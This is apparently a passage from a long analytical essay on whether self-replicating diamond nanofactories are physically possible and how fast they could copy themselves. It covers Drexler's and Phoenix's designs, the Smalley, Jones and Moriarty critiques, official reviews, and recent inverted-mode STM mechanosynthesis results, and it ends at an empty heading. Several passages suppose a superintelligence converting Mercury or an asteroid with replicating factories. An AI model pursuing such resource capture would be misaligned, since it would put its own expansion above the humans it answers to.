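The basic unit of this factory is a module with one computer, 8,192 working fabricators and 4,930 spares. Machinery joins the blocks that the fabricators make, eight at a time, doubling their width with each round. After 19 rounds they form a cube of diamond 10.5 centimetres across that weighs about 4 kilograms. The factory itself would weigh 9.4 kilograms and fill a box about a metre wide, a metre deep and half a metre high, most of it empty space or coolant. It would make a copy of itself folded up so that the copy could fit through its output opening.

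Making the first, smallest blocks takes nearly all the time, since moving and joining them takes only seconds. A fabricator would place the 1.4 billion atoms of a block in about three hours, or 130,000 atoms a second. Phoenix based this estimate on an assembler design by Merkle, who thought the mechanism might, with care, run fast enough to finish in 15 minutes. Phoenix calls the three-hour estimate "plausible, though not defensible" because there was no detailed fabricator design to base it on.

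The factory needs two or three of these cycles to produce its own weight, and Phoenix adds another to allow for radiation damage during construction. It can therefore copy itself in three or four cycles, or nine to twelve hours. Freitas and Merkle quote twelve hours.

| | Drexler's factory | Phoenix's factory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | about 1 kg | 9.4 kg |
| Output | 1 kg in 1 hour | 4 kg in 3 hours |
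| Waste heat | 1.1 kW | about 200 kW |
| Waste heat per kilogram of product | 1.1 kWh | 140 kWh |
| Time to copy itself | about 1 hour | 9 to 12 hours |

The two designs differ most in their waste heat. Phoenix allows 10⁻¹⁷ joules per atom, mostly for friction, and rounds the figure up because the friction can't be calculated for a device that hasn't been designed. Phoenix's factory would need nearly two litres of the icy coolant every second. A bacterium growing on glucose uses about 13 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, by the figures in Freitas and Merkle, which is between the two designs.

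Copying time determines whether matching a planet's mass takes days or weeks. With unlimited chemicals, power and cooling, a one-kilogram seed that doubles every hour would match the mass of Mercury in about three days. Under the same conditions, one of Phoenix's factories would need 75 doublings, which would take between four and five and a half weeks.

Phoenix also estimated how long it would take to get from a single fabricator to the first full-sized factory. Each system builds another with twice its capacity. The first 12 doublings take two cycles each, but once the machinery needs spares and computers, each doubling takes at least five. The total is 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days at three hours per cycle, if every design works the first time. A superintelligence that already had a working fabricator would therefore need more than a month to build its first desktop factory under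 this plan. One-hour cycles would cut that to 10 to 13 days.

### Assemblers, nanofactories and free-living replicators

In a conversation with Open Philanthropy (2015), Drexler said it was important to distinguish the manufacturing abilities described in *Engines of Creation* from those described in *Nanosystems*. People often use evidence for one kind of machine to support claims about another.

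An assembler is a microscopic device that can build things, including other assemblers, by mechanosynthesis. *Nanosystems* includes a minimal version as a step towards the factory. Freitas and Merkle describe it as about 100 nanometres on each side, with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms. It could work with an error rate as high as one in 100 million operations. At that rate, with one operation per atom, about four in five copies would have no mistakes, but a micron-sized block would have well over a thousand. Drexler would use sound waves to power and instruct this kind of device. It could copy itself only in a bath of suitable chemicals and only while somebody kept sending the signals.

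A nanofactory stays in one place, and its many specialised devices can copy it only by working together. It needs prepared chemicals, a power line, a flow of coolant and a file of instructions. Phoenix expects the file to be between 10 gigabytes and a terabyte. The one-hour and twelve-hour copying times are for machines of this kind.

A free-living replicator has to find and refine its own raw materials, collect its own energy and carry its own instructions. Grey goo would consist of these replicators.

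Phoenix and Drexler argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004) that manufacturing does not need free-living replicators. Production can grow exponentially if factories can make more factories, which they can do without being able to move around, live on natural resources or mutate. Phoenix and Drexler argued that leaving out those abilities makes a factory inherently safe. They accepted that physics allows runaway replicators, but thought that building one would be very difficult and that there would be little incentive to try. According to Open Philanthropy, Drexler also holds that grey goo could not arise by accident, because somebody would have to design it.

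That argument is convincing for industry on Earth, where suppliers can deliver chemicals and electricity. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence that wants to use an asteroid, because the superintelligence would have the incentive that manufacturers lack. It would not necessarily need microscopic free-living machines. A nanofactory that travelled with its own mining, refining and power equipment would also be a replicator if the whole set could reproduce itself.

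But all that equipment would slow replication. If each kilogram of Drexler's factory needed 99 kilograms of other machinery to keep it supplied, it would have to make 100 kilograms of equipment for each new set, and the doubling time would rise from one hour to about four days. Starting from one such set, converting Mercury would take about ten months instead of three days. The 99 kilograms is only an illustration, but the doubling time rises in proportion to the total mass of equipment needed per kilogram of factory. So nobody can apply a doubling time from *Nanosystems* to a space seed without knowing how much extra equipment the seed would need.

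### What the speed estimates assume

The copying times of one hour and nine to twelve hours rest on these assumptions:

- The parts are stiff enough that thermal vibration almost never carries a tool to the wrong place.
- The working spaces contain a vacuum, or in Phoenix's design possibly a thin inert gas, so that stray molecules do not react with the tools or the workpiece.
- Somebody supplies the factory with simple molecules of a known kind, and the sorting machinery removes nearly all the impurities.
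- Coolant carries heat away as fast as the machinery produces it, and equipment outside the factory freezes the coolant again.
- Errors are as rare as Drexler calculated, and spare devices take over when radiation destroys working ones. Phoenix estimates that a five-micron cube of machinery without spares would have a 98 per cent chance of failing in its first year.
- The factory can make every part that it contains, and each new copy works without a period of testing and repair.
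- Power comes from outside, and the factory does not have to build its own power supply. Phoenix estimates that a lightweight solar collector made this way would take a few days to recover the energy spent on making it, which is several times longer than the factory takes to copy itself.

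## The dispute over whether the machines are physically possible

Chemists and physicists have disputed several of these assumptions, especially those about stiffness, clean reactions and the factory's ability to make all its own parts. Some critics think such machines could never work. Others accept that physics allows some atomically precise manufacturing, but doubt that it could handle many materials or reach the speeds in *Nanosystems*. Even the milder objection is a problem for fast capture, because a working factory that took a month to copy itself would be far too slow to convert a planet in weeks.

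### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, was the most prominent scientist to call the machines impossible. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that the behaviour of each atom in a reaction depends on all the atoms around it. An assembler would therefore have to control many atoms at once, with a finger for each. But the fingers would also be made of atoms, so too few of them would fit into a space about a nanometre across. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought that atoms would often bond to the fingers and stay there, which he called the "sticky fingers" problem.

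Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced four letters in which the two men argued the point. In Drexler's scheme, the tool carries a reactive molecule whose atoms already hold each other in place, so the tool only has to bring the molecule to the right spot at the right angle. Drexler and several colleagues had also pointed out in 2001 that many reactions involve just two molecules. An assembler could fix one in place and hold the other with a single tool.

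A drawing printed with the letters shows how a tool might let go. The tool presses a reactive carbon group into a strained double bond on the workpiece, where the carbon attaches but remains double-bonded to the tool. Turning the tool 90 degrees breaks half of this second double bond, and pulling the tool away breaks the other half. Whether the tool sticks therefore depends on which bonds break most easily. Drexler and his colleagues accepted that stickiness would rule out some reactions but saw no reason to think it would rule out all of them, since ribosomes build proteins without running into either problem.

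By 2003 Smalley agreed that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he asked what an assembler would use in its place. Known enzymes need water. If assemblers need water too, he argued, they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and living things have never made steel, copper, aluminium, titanium or a crystal of silicon. If assemblers work without water, he said, they depend on a kind of chemistry that scientists have failed to find for centuries.

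Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring molecules together, and chemical groups fixed beside the reaction site would reproduce the helpful effects of a solvent or a catalyst. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes, for instance by chemical vapour deposition, in which a solid grows from a reactive gas. Drexler also argued that holding two molecules in the right position speeds up their reaction, because they collide in that position more than a trillion times a second. A machine performing a million operations a second would therefore give them about a million chances to react in each operation.

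Smalley replied that an arm could make two molecules react, but usually not in the way the designer wanted. He expected very few reactions to be reliable. This objection is stronger than the one about fingers, because a million collisions also give an unwanted reaction a million chances to occur. Vapour deposition doesn't answer it, because the gas adds atoms all over a surface without a tool to control where they go. But a few reliable reactions might be enough, since a factory made mostly of carbon and hydrogen needs them only for those two elements.

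Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works with single atoms and molecules, is also a sceptic, but he thinks Smalley misunderstood important parts of mechanosynthesis. In an interview reported in IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*, he called Smalley's objections to the chemistry flawed.

Moriarty found a narrower version of the fat fingers problem in one of the reactions in *Nanosystems*. One tool bonds to a carbon atom from the side, which loosens the hydrogen atom attached to it. A second tool then approaches from another direction and pulls the hydrogen off. The tools have to come within a few tenths of a nanometre of each other. In *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, a discussion on the blog Soft Machines, Moriarty argued that they would collide even if their tips were only a nanometre in radius. Hal Finney, another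 participant, answered that Drexler was describing mature technology, and that a critic would have to show that nobody could ever make a narrow enough tool. Finney is right that the collision does not prove the machines impossible, but it does mean that Drexler's drawing of the reaction is not evidence that suitable tools exist.

### Heat, friction and sticking

The physicist Richard Jones, who writes Soft Machines, concedes much more to Drexler than Smalley did. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, he objects that rigid machinery is poorly suited to the nanoscale. Heat keeps every part shaking, surfaces tend to stick together, and friction matters more because small parts have a large surface area relative to their volume.

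Drexler's solution to the shaking is to make the arm very stiff. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives the formula for how far heat will move a part away from its intended position:

**variance of position = kT ÷ stiffness**

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy, and *T* is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature *kT* is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, which scanning probe microscopes can achieve, the variance is 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres. The typical displacement is the square root of the variance, about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring atoms in diamond are about 0.15 nanometres apart, so the tip usually stays much closer to the correct atom than to its neighbours.

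But the tip has to hit the correct atom nearly every time. Suppose that displacements along one direction follow a bell curve, and that the tool makes a wrong bond whenever it is more than 0.1 nanometres off:

| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement | Chance of a wrong bond |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.035 nm | about 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 0.020 nm | about 1 in a million |
| 27 | 0.012 nm | about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

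Increasing the arm's stiffness by a factor of less than three cuts the error rate by a factor of a billion, to about the rate that Drexler calculated. An arm three times softer would make too many errors to be useful.

Jones accepts Drexler's method but thinks he applied it to too little of the machine. In *Nanosystems*, Drexler calculated the uncertainty in the position of an arm's tip. In a real factory, the base of the arm and the workpiece would shake too, but simulations of molecular machinery often hold the supports fixed. Freitas and Merkle agree that designers must consider the stiffness of everything between the tool tip and the workpiece. If the arm, its base and the workpiece each had a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, their combined stiffness would be only 3.3 newtons per metre, and the error rate would rise from one in a million to one in 200.

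Designers could reduce the errors by making the parts thicker or colder. Cooling the machinery to the temperature of liquid nitrogen has the same effect as making it nearly four times stiffer, which would lower the error rate in this example to about one in 50 million. Thermal motion therefore constrains the design but does not prove that the machines are impossible. Writing in 2005, Jones still wanted to see simulations of complicated machines in which both the mechanism and its mountings shook.

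Friction is harder to assess. Many mechanical devices fail as engineers shrink them, because their parts rub or permanently stick together. Oil would not help, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*, because a molecule of lubricant behaves more like grit at this scale. Jones accepts that clean diamond surfaces should slide easily by ordinary standards. But where he could compare Drexler's friction estimates with computer simulations, the estimates were much too low. Friction in nested carbon nanotubes, which are among the best molecular bearings known, also appears to be orders of magnitude higher than Drexler assumed.

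Freitas and Merkle (2008), in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, answered a later article by Jones. They pointed to superlubricity, an experimentally observed effect in which surfaces slide with very little friction because their atoms do not line up and so cannot lock together. They also said that sealed housings would keep stray particles out of the gears. Researchers have since looked for better ways to estimate friction losses. Hogg, Moses and Allis, in *Evaluating The Friction Of Rotary Joints In Molecular Machines*, calculate drag from the small random movements of a simulated bearing, which works even when the simulation is too short to show the bearing slowing down. They applied this method to nested nanotubes and to a proposed joint that turns on single chemical bonds inside a diamond-like housing.

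Higher friction would probably slow the machines down rather than stop them, but it could change the capture time from days to weeks. Suppose that drag produces most of a factory's heat, and that this heat rises with the square of the speed. If drag is 100 times worse than Drexler expected, the factory can keep its heat output the same by running at a tenth of the speed. A factory that would have copied itself in an hour then takes ten hours. With unlimited supplies, a one-kilogram seed would take about a month, instead of three days, to grow to the mass of Mercury.

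### Surfaces that change shape

Moriarty and Phoenix exchanged 56 pages of letters about mechanosynthesis in late 2004 and early 2005. They began with Freitas's proposal for making one of the first tools. A small molecule would hold the carbon atoms to be placed, and a diamond crystal shaped like an upside-down pyramid would grow from it, large enough to serve as a handle.

Moriarty doubted that the crystal would grow into an upside-down pyramid. An earlier experiment had grown diamond from seed molecules, but not in that shape. In the opening instalment of *Is mechanosynthesis feasible?*, Phoenix pointed out that Freitas had also suggested lowering a broken microscope tip onto the molecule and letting the two bond. But Freitas had already called the resulting tool inferior, because the experimenter could not control how many molecules attached or at what angle.

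The reaction also looked unreliable. A reader following the debate noted that Freitas and Merkle had used more than five years of computer processor time to find a tool that might place a pair of carbon atoms correctly 20 per cent of the time. At that rate, and with no way to correct mistakes, the chance of ten correct placements in a row is about one in ten million, and Drexler's factory needs far more than ten. The result shows how much searching remained, but it covers only one early tool and doesn't rule out a reliable one.

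Moriarty's broader concern was about surfaces. Atoms inside a crystal have neighbours on all sides, but atoms at the surface have spare bonds, and they often shift into a new arrangement to use them up. This is called surface reconstruction. A machine that places atoms one after another needs a surface that stays as the designer drew it. In Soft Machines, Moriarty listed the properties that such a surface must have:

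- almost no spare bonds, so that it does not react with the wrong thing
- high barriers to movement, so that a newly placed atom does not wander off
- bonds that point in definite directions, so that each atom has a definite place

Diamond and silicon surfaces capped with hydrogen have these properties, and Moriarty expected a limited number of mechanosynthesis steps to work on them. He did not expect the same of most other materials.

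Jones raised a similar worry that the surfaces of the finished parts could turn into graphite-like carbon. Some very small diamond clusters are most stable with such a coating, and the gears in *Nanosystems* have strained bonds and a lot of surface. Supporters reply that hydrogen caps prevent this change. Freitas and Merkle say that most nanodiamonds do not turn to graphite if their surfaces are properly capped. A participant in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an online discussion of Jones's criticisms, gives the example of adamantane, a ten-carbon fragment of the diamond structure capped with hydrogen, which melts at 270°C and crystallises again without turning into graphite.

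Adamantane is good evidence that small diamond-like structures can be stable, but it is a compact cage with little strain, and a gear tooth or a thin rod might behave differently. Moriarty also noted that a perfect surface is never the most stable state above absolute zero, because a few defects always lower the free energy. That alone does not make the machines unworkable. Diamond is less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, yet it lasts because the barrier to change is high. As Jones recognised, designers would need to calculate the equivalent barrier for each part and compare it with the energy available inside a hot, working machine.

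Much of the argument concerned how wide a range of products Drexler had promised. *Engines of Creation* describes "universal assemblers" that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Moriarty thought this was plainly wrong, and Drexler now rejects the phrase as a description of his proposal. Open Philanthropy reports that he does not include a universal assembler in APM. The narrower claim is easier to defend, and it would be enough for a self-replicating factory if every part of the factory could be made from the short list of materials that work. Nobody has shown that this is possible, and the materials would have to suffice for the factory's motors, wiring and computers as well as its arms.

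Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, called computer-controlled chemistry with single atoms and molecules a valid concept, but found that *Nanosystems* lacked the detailed chemistry for a particular material. Jones describes one basic cycle in Soft Machines' *Quotations for the week*. A tool would remove the hydrogen cap from a chosen point, collect a building block, move it to that point, bond it there and replace the cap. When Moriarty was writing, nobody had used a mechanical tool to remove a single hydrogen atom in the way Drexler described. Moriarty later set up his own experiments, and IEEE Spectrum reported that his work on silicon was going better than his work on diamond.

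### From single reactions to a whole factory

Phoenix assumed a working fabricator and designed the rest of the nanofactory. Engineers often work this way. A programmer, for example, can ignore individual transistors because the layers beneath the program behave predictably. Moriarty and Jones doubted that a nanofactory could have such independent layers. The reactions that work determine the shapes of the surfaces, and those shapes limit which blocks can join. A change in the chemistry could therefore force a redesign of the whole factory.

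Phoenix thought the critics were asking too much. He argued that even complicated systems behave predictably within certain ranges, and that above a few nanometres engineers can describe many mechanical properties without following each atom. Jones answered that some separation between layers might well turn out to be possible, but that designers could not assume it from the start. He seems right about this. Phoenix's calculations show what a factory could do with a suitable fabricator, but they do not make it more likely that anyone can build one.

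Jones cites the electric motor as an example of a component that exists only in outline. Drexler proposed something like a Van de Graaff generator running in reverse. Electrons would jump across tiny gaps between different materials, and the current would depend so strongly on the width of each gap that a little thermal motion could disrupt it. Drexler did not specify the materials, and Jones expects that any metal would raise the same problems of surface stability.

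The other example is the set of rotors that let molecules into the factory. Drexler based his argument partly on the pumps in cell membranes, which can distinguish one substance from another. But those pumps are flexible, and they can tolerate errors. Calcium pumps do not have to keep out every sodium ion, whereas a nanofactory would have to keep out nearly every molecule of water and oxygen, because these could damage the tools. Drexler's remedy of putting several rotors in a row works in theory if each one rejects most impurities independently. Jones wanted a design for a rigid rotor that would reject impurities this way.

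Making the machinery general-purpose is a further difficulty. *Nanosystems are poorly abstracted*, an essay about many kinds of molecular machines, compares them with a robot that runs on ordinary electricity and follows digital instructions, so that the same power supply and control system can serve for almost any task. Most existing molecular machines are not like this. Structures made of folded DNA, for example, get their energy from the folding itself, and designers have to work out a new pattern for each shape. Drexler's factory would in theory be like the robot, since it would run on electric power and a file of instructions, but no molecular machine yet built comes close to working this way.

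Supporters acknowledge that much of this work remains. Freitas and Merkle call the problems Jones raised well-known research challenges and say there are many others. According to *Remaining Technical Challenges for Achieving Positional Diamondoid Molecular Manufacturing and Diamondoid Nanofactories*, a page on the website that carries their book, researchers would have to overcome a great many of these challenges just to show that the approach is feasible. The missing designs do not prove that a factory is impossible, but a self-copying factory needs all of them to work together, so it is much less certain than any single reaction.

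### What living cells prove

Supporters often answer all these objections by pointing out that living cells are already molecular replicators, so nobody can say that physics forbids them.

According to the Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?*, Jones agrees with Drexler that biology proves a very capable nanotechnology is possible. But he does not think biology supports Drexler's particular machines, because those machines would work on different principles. Proteins are soft, and many of them depend on the random thermal motion that a rigid machine has to resist. The parts of a cell find one another by drifting through water and sticking together, which would be faults in Drexler's factory.

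| Claim | Do living cells prove it? |
|---|---|
| Molecular machines can follow coded instructions | Yes, ribosomes do |
| A replicator can copy itself within hours | Yes, in water with dissolved nutrients |
| Rigid parts can do precise chemistry in a vacuum | No |
| One system can make metals, semiconductors and diamond | No |
| A replicator can grow on dry rock in space | No |

Cells follow fairly general instructions when they make proteins, but *Nanosystems are poorly abstracted* points out that this does not make them general-purpose builders. A ribosome can make almost any protein, but it cannot make a steel gear. A protein's function also depends on how it folds, so a designer who wants a new function has to work backwards to a sequence that will fold into the right shape.

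Freitas and Merkle accept that biology already works, but argue in their book that diamond-like parts would be stronger, stiffer, more durable and less reactive than biological ones, with less friction and thermal vibration. These advantages may be real, since engineers often outperform living things by using materials that no organism can make. But the evidence for them comes from calculations about diamond, and the existence of bacteria does not strengthen it. Jones told GiveWell, a charity evaluator, that atomically precise manufacturing was unlikely to outperform organisms at their own tasks, according to *A conversation with Richard Jones on September 30, 2014* (2014).

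If Smalley had been right and every molecular assembler needed water, fast replicators might still be possible on Earth as engineered microbes. In space, they would need sealed containers of liquid water, and a growing colony would have to build more of them. Its doubling time would then depend on how fast it could make tanks, pumps and heaters as well as cells.

### What official reviews concluded

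Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering dismissed molecular manufacturing in their 2004 report on nanotechnology. They said they had seen no evidence in peer-reviewed research that such machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists or industry in developing them. Open Philanthropy found that only two pages of the report dealt with the subject. The academies cited the letters between Drexler and Smalley, one paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of the Harvard chemist George Whitesides. They seemed to have mobile assemblers in mind rather than fixed factories, so it is unclear how far their conclusion applies to the machines in *Nanosystems*.

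The US National Research Council published a review in 2006 at the request of Congress. The committee spent four pages on the question. It did not identify any specific errors in Drexler's calculations, but it did not accept them as a reliable guide either. It concluded that nobody could yet predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such systems would eventually achieve, and recommended funding experiments.

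The committee's conclusion weakens the claim of capture within weeks more than the claim that the machines are possible. Speed, errors and energy use determine a factory's doubling time. If they can't be predicted, nobody can rely on a doubling time of one hour, even if the factory would work.

Open Philanthropy's 2015 review found no scientific consensus and no generally accepted proof or refutation. Its staff had not tried to judge the technical arguments themselves and relied mainly on interviews with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones, Moriarty and the scientist Adam Marblestone. These five generally thought that physics probably allows atomically precise manufacturing in some form, even though two of them were well-known critics. But "some form" could mean much less than a factory that copies itself, and Open Philanthropy was unsure which abilities, including speed and self-replication, each person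 considered realistic.

### Impossible, difficult or within reach

Smalley remained convinced that a self-replicating mechanical nanobot could never exist. Few later critics went that far, and the evidence does not support his conclusion. His argument about fingers applied to machines that Drexler had not proposed, and in his argument about water he overlooked how much chemistry happens without it.

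Moriarty and Jones think that some of the technology is possible but very difficult. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, Moriarty said that atomically precise manufacturing was probably feasible for a fairly narrow range of materials. He considered silicon more promising than diamond because large, flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. He thought that, optimistically, researchers might be able to use microscopes to build small three-dimensional objects atom by atom by around 2044, though not in large quantities. He considered advanced manufacturing extremely unlikely before then.

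Jones is less sure that anyone can build Drexler's factory. Drexler would begin with soft machines made from biological molecules and use them to build harder ones. Jones would also start with soft machines, but he cannot see how anyone would get from a system that works in water to one that has to exclude it. He told GiveWell that he could not rule out the transition on specific technical grounds. In *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones is doubtful about grey goo but still hopeful that a radical form of nanotechnology could benefit society.

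Supporters think the machines are within reach, given enough effort. Drexler and Phoenix told Open Philanthropy that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade with substantial funding and agreement on how to proceed. A reader recalled on Soft Machines that Phoenix's Center for Responsible Nanotechnology had earlier said a diamond nanofactory could exist as early as 2010 and would exist by 2025, but 2025 has passed without one.

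The two sides also disagree about what the slow progress means. Freitas and Merkle wrote in 2008 that researchers had not yet worked intensively on diamond-like nanomachinery, so the lack of results was not evidence against it. Jones replies that scientists have done much relevant work under other names. He estimates that about £1 billion has been invested in scanning tunnelling microscopy alone, and blames the slow progress mainly on the difficulty of the science. Both may be right, because that work has tested how single atoms and molecules behave on surfaces, while nobody has paid for a serious attempt to design and build a complete factory. The slow progress is therefore stronger evidence that the individual reactions are hard than that a factory made from them would fail.

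All of these forecasts assume that humans do the research. A superintelligence might find working reactions much faster, but it could not make an unstable surface stable or remove the need to keep each tool in place to within a fraction of an atom's width.

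## What laboratories have achieved in building with atomic precision

Researchers have been able to position a tool with atomic precision since the 1980s, using the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM). An STM holds a sharp tip within about a nanometre of a surface and applies a small voltage, so that electrons cross the gap. The current changes steeply with the width of the gap, so tracking it as the tip moves back and forth maps the surface atom by atom. The tip can also push or pull the atoms beneath it.

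### Moving single atoms, 1990 to 2024

In 1990 Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had dragged xenon atoms across a nickel surface with an STM to spell the company's initials. Xenon hardly reacts with anything, so the atoms only rested on the metal. The experiment showed that an instrument could put an atom in a chosen place, but mechanosynthesis also requires bonding the atom there.

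Breaking bonds proved easier. By 1995 researchers could use electrons from an STM tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off a silicon surface. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes this as still an important way to make atomic-scale devices. The exposed silicon reacts with a gas, and researchers have used this process to build a transistor around a single phosphorus atom. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the method gives true atomic precision for only a few elements.

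In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues came closer to what Drexler had described. They used the tip of an atomic force microscope, which measures the force between tip and surface, to press gently on a silicon crystal. They removed one chosen silicon atom and also put a single atom back into a vacancy. They applied no voltage, so mechanical force alone broke and made the bonds. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues drew patterns at room temperature by swapping atoms between tip and surface. The weakness of this kind of work was that experimenters rarely knew exactly which atoms were at the end of the tip, and every contact could rearrange them.

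Freitas and Merkle meanwhile used computer calculations to design a minimal set of nine molecular tools for building diamond, which they published in 2008. The tools would be made of carbon, hydrogen and germanium. One would remove hydrogen, and another would place a pair of carbon atoms. The calculations also covered recharging the tools and using them to make more tools. Nobody has built the set. A later Canadian patent, *Improved Systems and Methods for Mechanosynthesis*, names Freitas, Merkle and seven colleagues as inventors. It is owned by CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

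In *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, Allis traces the company's work back to Nanofactory Corporation, which Allis joined in 2008 and the Canadian Bank Note Company bought in 2017. The Canadian government has helped pay for the work. CBN published its first experimental paper, *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry*, in August 2025. It describes molecules that stand on silicon and, once activated, hold out one carbon atom with two hydrogens attached, nearly the smallest building block possible.

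### Turning the microscope upside down

In December 2025, Barrera and colleagues, all at CBN, showed a way around the problem of the unknown tip. An ordinary STM moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In their inverted mode, the moving part has a flat end, and molecules standing on the surface below serve as the sharp points.

The moving part is a silicon chip with a pyramid about a fifth of a millimetre tall. Heating the chip at 1,200°C for five minutes leaves a clean, flat terrace at the top of the pyramid, tens of nanometres across, where the atoms form a regular, well-known pattern. The researchers build on this terrace. When the chip passes over one of the molecules, current flows through the molecule and the microscope records an image of the chip. The molecules also serve as chemical tools, so the researchers can make a change with one molecule and then move to another to inspect the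 result.

Each tool is a small diamond-like cage (adamantane) with a germanium atom in place of one carbon. Three legs fix the cage to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sticks up from the germanium, with an iodine atom on the end as a protective cap. Raising the voltage removes the iodine and exposes a very reactive carbon atom.

Barrera and colleagues first used this tool to pull single hydrogen atoms off a hydrogen-coated chip. They lined up the tool with an atom, set the voltage to zero, brought the tool and chip 0.2 nanometres closer together and then separated them. If a new image showed no change, they tried again 0.05 nanometres deeper. Hydrogen bonds more strongly to the tool's carbon than to silicon, by about 2 electronvolts, but at a distance an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts keeps it on the chip. Bringing the tool and chip together shrinks the barrier until the hydrogen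 moves across, so the reaction works even at 4.4 degrees above absolute zero, where there is almost no heat to help it.

The tool removed a single hydrogen atom in 27 of 28 trials. In seven of those 27, it took one from the wrong place, so it succeeded completely in 20 of 28 trials (71 per cent). When the researchers then tried to remove a second atom next to the first, they removed one hydrogen atom in all 24 trials and the right one in 21. The only outright failure happened when a tool apparently broke. The next approach went too deep and stripped hydrogen from a large area, and the chip needed a new coating.

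Barrera and colleagues also report behaviour they cannot yet explain. Only some of the molecules give a good image of a hydrogen-coated chip, and some change abruptly during use and stop working. The depth at which the reaction happens also varies between attempts.

### Placing carbon

A builder also has to add atoms. In May 2026 Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, reported that they had used the same tool to place pairs of carbon atoms on a hydrogen-coated silicon chip at 4 kelvin. Each transfer took several steps:

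1. Voltage pulses removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip, one on each side of a groove between rows of silicon atoms.
2. The researchers moved the tool away from the site and removed its iodine cap.
3. They centred the tool under the two bare silicon atoms and set the voltage to zero.
4. They brought the tool closer in steps of 0.05 nanometres, backing off to take an image after each one, until the image changed.
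5. They moved to a fresh molecule and used it to inspect the site.

The reactive carbon bonds to the silicon as the tool approaches. As the tool pulls away, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair settles across the groove. The researchers could then repeat the procedure on top of a pair that was already there, which turned it into a chain of four carbon atoms. To show that the steps could follow one another, they made two such chains side by side:

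| Intended result | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| A second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| One pair extended to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| The other pair extended as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of completing the sequence without an error. The largest pattern was an X made of nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. Individual pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

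An STM image does not show which element each atom is, so Cowie and colleagues identified the structures by comparing their images with simulated ones. Another CBN paper, *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene* (2026), supports the identification. It describes making the same carbon pairs differently, by using electrons to strip hydrogen from small molecules on silicon.

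Theory did not predict the high success rate. For the carbon to stay on the chip, its bond to germanium has to break before its bond to silicon. The calculated strengths of the two bonds were within about one per cent of each other, with the germanium bond slightly stronger, yet in practice the germanium bond nearly always broke first. Designing a long series of such reactions would require either calculations that can predict much finer differences than this or a laboratory test of each reaction.

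### Adding and removing atoms at the same site

The chip's surface also affected the results. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026) reports trials of the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. The tool left its carbon pair behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it kept the carbon and pulled a silicon atom off the chip. Blue and colleagues say this unpredictability limited them to about five targeted steps in a row.

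They then made silicon removal the normal result by replacing the tool's germanium atom with carbon, which holds the carbon pair more tightly, and shortening the legs. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. A tool with a true failure rate of one per cent could still plausibly succeed 163 times in a row.

With the new tool, Blue and colleagues carved an L-shaped pattern by removing about ten silicon atoms. They had already combined the two operations with the original tool, for instance by placing a carbon pair and then removing a silicon atom on either side of it. They also demonstrated a simple kind of error correction by using a tool to pick up a stray silicon atom that one removal had left on the surface.

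### Which objections the experiments answer

CBN's results show that positioned carbon chemistry can be done. Contrary to what Smalley expected, CBN's tools work in a vacuum, usually make the intended bond, and release what they carry. In gene-h's (2026) online discussion of *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Silicon*, the commenter jeremybarton wrote that the basic question of feasibility is now closed and that the next problem is building enough manipulators.

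The results also fit Moriarty's prediction that a limited number of steps would work on hydrogen-capped silicon. CBN has not yet tested his doubts about most other materials, because it has built only on silicon.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the effects of heat. At 4 kelvin, the variance in a tool's position is about a seventieth of its value at room temperature. At 77 kelvin, where tools shake more, CBN has so far reported only silicon removal. A factory running at room temperature would need much stiffer tools to be equally accurate.

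The structures are very small and nearly flat. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview of the CBN papers, notes that the longest continuous piece of carbon has four atoms and is not a diamond lattice. Nobody has yet used these tools to build a solid block, free a finished part from the surface or fit two parts together. The objections about friction and the stability of small diamond parts therefore remain untested, because there are no parts to test them on.

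### The distance to a replicator

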